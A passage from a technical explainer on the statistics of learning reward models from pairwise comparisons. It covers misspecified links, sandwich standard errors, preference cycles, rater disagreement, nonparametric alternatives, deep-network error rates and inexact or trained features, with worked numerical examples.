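A wrong link preserves the ranking if it multiplies every gap by the same factor. But flips shrink large gaps by a larger factor than small ones, and Thurstone noise stretches large gaps by a larger factor than small ones. Either distortion can reverse the order of options that nobody compared directly. Take θ*=(2,−1) again, with 10% flips, and suppose half the pairs have x=(1,0) and half have x=(0,1). The fitted weights converge to 1.42 and −0.78. Fulfilling one more request in 190 extra words raises an answer's true reward by 0.1 but lowers its fitted reward by 0.06, and collecting more comparisons of these two kinds doesn't correct the error.

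The limit also depends on which pairs raters compare. With a single feature, θ*=3 and 10% flips, θ† is 1.83 if every pair has x=1, 1.09 if every pair has x=2, and 1.33 for an equal mix. A rule for selecting informative pairs would affect only the precision of the estimate if the model were correct, but when the model is wrong it also changes the value the estimate converges to.

Gaussian difference vectors with mean zero are an exception. For any link that rises with the gap, θ† is then a positive multiple of θ*, so the ranking is right. This holds because x splits into a part proportional to the true gap and an independent remainder. If scaling θ* by some factor makes the expected gradient zero along the first part, it makes it zero in every direction.

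A developer who knows the flip rate can fit the link 0.1+0.8F(t) and recover θ*, although the loss is no longer convex. If the rate is unknown, the developer can estimate it from pairs with very large reward gaps, where the better option wins only 90% of the time.

### The error bound and the standard errors

The √(d/n) bound on the Σ-error still holds when the model is wrong, with θ† in place of θ*, where θ† minimises the expected loss over the bounded set for the given list of pairs. The proof needs independent labels, so that the noise terms y_i−p_i are independent with mean zero, where p_i is the true win probability in comparison i. It also needs the expected loss not to slope downwards from θ† towards θ̂, which holds because θ† minimises a convex function. The explicit bound, including its constants, therefore applies to any independent labels, but it no longer guarantees that the estimate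 is close to the true reward.

The standard errors change, because the covariance of the estimate is now approximately (1/n)·H⁻¹VH⁻¹ instead of the usual H⁻¹/n, as for rankings split into pairs. Here H is the Hessian at θ† and V is the covariance of one comparison's contribution to the gradient. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula, and the standard reference is a 1982 paper by Halbert White on maximum likelihood in misspecified models. If the model is correct and the labels are independent, V equals H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹/n.

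In the equal mix of pairs with x=1 and x=2, H is 0.206 and V is 0.248. The true variance is then 5.8/n, but standard software reports 4.9/n, so a nominal 95% interval contains θ† about 93% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, a 95% interval based on the true variance runs from about 1.18 to 1.48. The sandwich formula corrects the interval's width, but the centre is still near 1.33 when the true weight is 3.

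If each rater judges many pairs, labels from the same rater may be correlated. V should then be the covariance of each rater's total contribution to the gradient, as it was for whole rankings.

### Preferences that fit no reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that A beats B and the log odds that B beats C add up to the log odds that A beats C. Real preferences may violate this and can even form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted model gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

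The ranking here depends entirely on how often each pair was compared. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and each of the other two pairs gets 10%, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last, even though C beats A 70% of the time. If most comparisons were between B and C instead, B would come first.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* suggests checking for misspecification in simple settings with standard tests of independence, because the Bradley–Terry model is certain to fit if the chosen and rejected answers to each prompt are independent. The paper warns that the model may be wrong when, for example, someone wrote the chosen answer by editing the rejected one. But the model can hold exactly even when the two are strongly dependent, as happens when Bradley–Terry raters compare only neighbours in a chain of options. A more direct test is to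 check whether the log odds add up around triangles of options, though this takes many labels per pair.

The paper also tests what training recovers when no reward fits. The researchers altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences among 16 options so that no reward could reproduce them, while leaving the nearest reward unchanged. They then trained a small network on each version:

| Comparisons | Reward error, model correct | Reward error, model wrong | Win-probability error, model correct | Win-probability error, model wrong |
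|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The learned rewards approach the nearest reward equally well whether the model is right or wrong. When the model is wrong, the predicted win probabilities stay further from the true ones, and more data can remove only part of that error.

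### Raters who disagree

Pooling comparisons from raters with different tastes can also break the model. Suppose 40% of raters prefer answer A by a gap of 5 and 60% prefer answer B by a gap of 2. A then wins 46.9% of comparisons, so the fitted gap is 0.12 in favour of B, even though the average gap over all raters is 0.8 in favour of A. The fit depends mostly on how many raters are on each side and much less on how strongly they feel. Whether it should is a value judgement.

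Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap. A pair that splits raters into two passionate camps looks the same as a pair that leaves everyone indifferent. They use a version of Thurstone's model in which each answer has both a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The first answer wins with probability

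Φ((r₁−r₂)/√(s₁²+s₂²)),

where Φ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

Comparisons alone can't determine r and s. Fang and colleagues prove that the probabilities stay the same if one adds a constant to every mean, or multiplies all means and standard deviations by the same factor. If that factor had to be the same for every prompt, fixing it would only mean choosing a unit, as in Thurstone's model. But raters usually compare only answers to the same prompt, so the factor can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any probability. Comparisons therefore can't show whether raters disagree more about one prompt than about another.

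The proposed remedy is to give individual answers two coarse labels, such as whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. In the model, these labels record whether the perceived reward exceeds thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values of Φ⁻¹ at the two probabilities. Then

s = (τ₂−τ₁)/(z₁−z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

If the thresholds are 0 and 2, and 84% of raters put an answer above the lower one and 50% put it above the upper one, the answer's mean is 2 and its standard deviation is about 2. If 98% put it above the lower threshold instead, the mean would still be 2 but the standard deviation would be about 1.

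Fang and colleagues prove that with both kinds of labels the estimates of r and s converge, if the two functions are smooth and bounded. They also report better reward models and policies than the baselines on four data sets with disagreeing annotators. However, they made the coarse labels by cutting the scores of an external reward model or a language-model judge at two quantiles, while the theory requires the thresholds to apply to the same perceived rewards that the comparisons are based on. Labels from one judge may reflect its errors as much as disagreement among people.

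### What it costs to assume less

One could drop the scalar reward and estimate each pair's win probability separately. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, work out the cost in a simple example. There are K answers to one prompt, raters judge each pair m times, and a scalar reward does exist, with win probability ½+r_i−r_j. With probability at least 1−δ, the largest error in any win probability is at most

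- √(log(K(K−1)/δ)/(2m)) if each pair is estimated separately,
- √(2(K−1)·log(2K/δ)/(mK²)) if the estimator uses the scalar reward.

The ratio of the two bounds grows like √K, where K is the number of answers. At 95% confidence, getting the same bound without the reward takes about 3.5 times as many labels for 10 answers and 37 times as many for 100.

These are only upper bounds, but the advantage also appears in the variances. When the answers are of nearly equal quality, estimating a win probability separately gives exactly K/2 times the variance of estimating it from rewards. Using rewards lowers the variance because every comparison of an answer contributes to all the predictions about it.

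If there is no scalar reward, pooling comparisons across pairs causes an error that more data cannot remove. In the 70% cycle, the pooled estimate converges to 50%, an error of 20 percentage points. Estimating each pair separately gives a smaller typical error, 19 points, with only six comparisons per pair.

An intermediate assumption is that the options have an order, with no particular link function. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies this assumption, known as strong stochastic transitivity. If A ranks above B and B above C, it requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B. Earlier work cited there showed that this flexibility reduces statistical efficiency by only logarithmic factors when raters compare all pairs or a random selection. The large loss of efficiency in the example of Formenti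 and colleagues therefore comes from giving up the order as well as the link function.

The choice of pairs matters much more without a link, though. In a parametric model such as Bradley–Terry, a connected comparison graph is enough to recover all the rewards from unlimited data. Pananjady and colleagues prove that this can fail when only an order is assumed. Suppose a of the d options were never compared with one another. Then no method can guarantee a mean squared error in the win probabilities below

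a(a−1)/(4d²),

even with unlimited labels for every compared pair.

For example, if the option at the centre of a star graph is the best and raters never err, it wins every comparison, and the labels contain no information about the order of the rest. With 100 options, the bound is 0.243, whereas guessing 50% for every pair has an error of at most 0.248. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same star needs only about twice as many comparisons as the complete graph when the options are nearly tied, entirely because the link lets us infer each option's reward from its win rate against the centre.

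Pananjady and colleagues show that randomly assigning the options to positions in the graph makes consistent estimation possible again for many common graphs. The only feature of the graph that then affects their estimators' error is how many other options each option is compared with. Random assignment doesn't help much with a star, since all but one of its options are compared with only one other.

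### Rewards that the features cannot express

The noise model may be right while the reward is not linear in the features, most simply because a feature is missing. In the earlier example with difference vectors (g, g+0.1h), answers that fulfil more requests are also longer. Suppose the frozen network records only length. The weight on length then converges to about 0.97, although its true value is −1, because length is correlated with the missing count of fulfilled requests. The model predicts new pairs of this kind well, but it would give higher rewards to padded answers.

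*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* extends its bound to the general case, where the true reward can lie outside the allowed class. The extended bound has two new terms that don't shrink with n. One is the mean squared error of the best allowed reward on the test pairs, which is unavoidable for a method that converges to that reward. The other is (ε/γ)² divided by the connectivity, where ε is the typical error in the win probabilities predicted by the best allowed reward. If the reward range is 4 and ε is 5 percentage points, (ε/γ)² is already 8.

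For linear rewards, the term with ε is unnecessary. It allows for the loss sloping downwards from the best allowed reward towards the estimate. As in the proof for θ†, this can't happen if the allowed set is convex, but it can happen for neural networks, since a network of the same architecture may not be able to compute the average of two networks' reward functions.

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues consider a reward that is smooth but not linear in its parameters. Their bound on the parameter error then has an extra term that doesn't shrink with n. This term grows with the largest second derivative of the reward with respect to the parameters and is zero if the reward is linear. It arises because a non-linear reward adds a label-dependent part to the Hessian of the loss, which may cancel the curvature from the rest. A worst-case bound on this part is proportional to the second derivative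 of the reward times the squared distance between θ̂ and θ*. Unless we know that θ̂ is close to θ*, we can bound this distance only by the size of the allowed parameter set, which doesn't depend on n.

The leftover term can reflect actual error in θ̂ that more comparisons don't remove. If the reward is θ²φ for a single feature φ, the parameters 2 and −2 give identical rewards, so comparisons can't distinguish them. Neural networks have many such duplicates, for example from swapping two hidden units. If θ* has no duplicates, the leftover term overstates the error for large n. The part of the Hessian that depends on the labels averages to zero at θ*, so once θ̂ is close to θ*, the error shrinks at the usual rate.

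### Guarantees for deep networks

Duplicates do no harm if one measures the error in the rewards instead of the weights. Luo and colleagues, whose margin condition came up earlier, do this for fully connected networks. They assume that

- the true reward is bounded and has β derivatives, roughly speaking, as a function of d inputs between 0 and 1;
- −log F is strictly convex, as in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models;
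- every prompt has the same finite list of possible answers, and the comparison graph of these answers is well connected.

If the network's size is right for n, the mean squared error in the rewards is at most of order

n^(−β/(d+2β)),

times log²n and a constant that depends on the number of answers, γ and the connectivity of the graph. For a linear reward, halving the squared error takes twice as many comparisons. With ten inputs and β=2, this bound requires 128 times as many. With 2,048 inputs the factor has more than 300 digits, so the theorem says nothing useful about a network that reads the hidden state of a language model.

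Part of this slowness is unavoidable if smoothness is the only assumption, because a smooth function of many variables can vary in too many ways. Even with direct numerical measurements of the function, the best possible exponent is only twice as large. Real rewards may have a simpler structure that makes them easier for networks to learn, but the theorem doesn't assume such structure.

Combining the error bound with the margin condition gives a regret of order n^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2α))), where a larger α means fewer near-ties. In the example with ten inputs, the rate improves from n^(−1/21) without the condition to almost n^(−1/7) as α approaches 1.

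Luo and colleagues ran experiments with ten inputs, two answers, a sine-shaped reward and 16,384 training comparisons. They varied the network's width from 4 to 4,096 and its depth from 3 to 13 layers. Regret first fell as the networks grew and then rose again, as the theory predicts, but many different sizes did almost equally well. For β=2 and this amount of data, the theorem's formulas give a network far larger than any they tested, with a width of about a million and a depth of about 48,000.

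A second experiment replaced the win probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose with the share of replaced pairs, which the researchers take as evidence that clear preferences matter. But the replacement values were unrelated to the true rewards, so the labels for those pairs were essentially coin flips, and the experiment tests the effect of random answers more than that of real near-ties. With 80% of pairs replaced, 16,384 labels carry at most as much information as 655 clean ones.

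### Inexact features

The features may also contain errors. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) considers an agent that can't observe everything that matters, such as a user's goals. The agent infers probabilities for the hidden state from the interaction so far, using a learned model of how that state changes. The features are averages weighted by these probabilities, so errors in the learned model cause errors in the difference vectors. The labels still follow the Bradley–Terry model with the correct features.

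Let ε be the average error in the inferred probabilities. The bound on the parameter error has three parts:

- a statistical term of order √(d/(γ²n)), up to logarithms;
- a term for the wrong features, of order ε/(γ√ζ);
- a term of order √ζ, where ζ is a small constant added to the data covariance to cope with poorly covered directions.

The last two terms also depend on the length of the interaction and the bounds on features and parameters. Zolnouri and Cayci choose ζ in proportion to ε, which makes both of order √ε. More comparisons reduce only the statistical term, so they soon stop improving the guarantee unless the model of the hidden state improves too.

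The bound is far from tight. For one-step interactions, features and parameters of length at most 1, and ε=0.01, the part that doesn't shrink with more comparisons is about 3, while the largest error the bounded set allows is just over 4. If the comparisons cover every direction well, ζ is unnecessary and the remaining error should be of order ε instead of √ε, because a small change in the features shifts the gradient by a proportionally small amount.

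Zolnouri and Cayci note that a non-linear reward would add an approximation error. Their reward analysis also works with other ways of inferring the hidden state, as long as the error in the inferred probabilities has a known bound.

### When the features are trained too

None of these results gives a usable sample size for a language model whose lower layers change during reward training. Zhu and colleagues list confidence bounds for slowly changing features as an open problem. Fang and colleagues train the whole network in practice, but their convergence theorem applies to functions of a fixed feature vector. Zolnouri and Cayci require the learned features to be accurate before reward learning begins. The theorem by Luo and colleagues covers training every layer, but it assumes training finds the best weights and leaves open whether any algorithm can do so.

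For a fully trained network, the limit is still the nearest reward in KL divergence, again if training finds the best network. The network will therefore approximate win probabilities on pairs like those in the data, but this result doesn't establish how many comparisons that takes or how the network will behave on other pairs.

The linear bounds also assume that the label noise has mean zero given the difference vectors. Training the features breaks this assumption because it makes the difference vectors depend on the labels. A large network may even adapt its features until some θ fits every training label, in which case the last layer has no finite estimate, however large n is.

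Splitting the data avoids this problem. A developer can train the whole network on one half of the comparisons, freeze its features, and refit only the last layer on the other half. If the labels in the two halves are independent, the explicit bound holds for the refitted layer, with n equal to the size of the second half. The bound limits the layer's distance to θ†, the best last layer for those features, so it doesn't include error from the features themselves.
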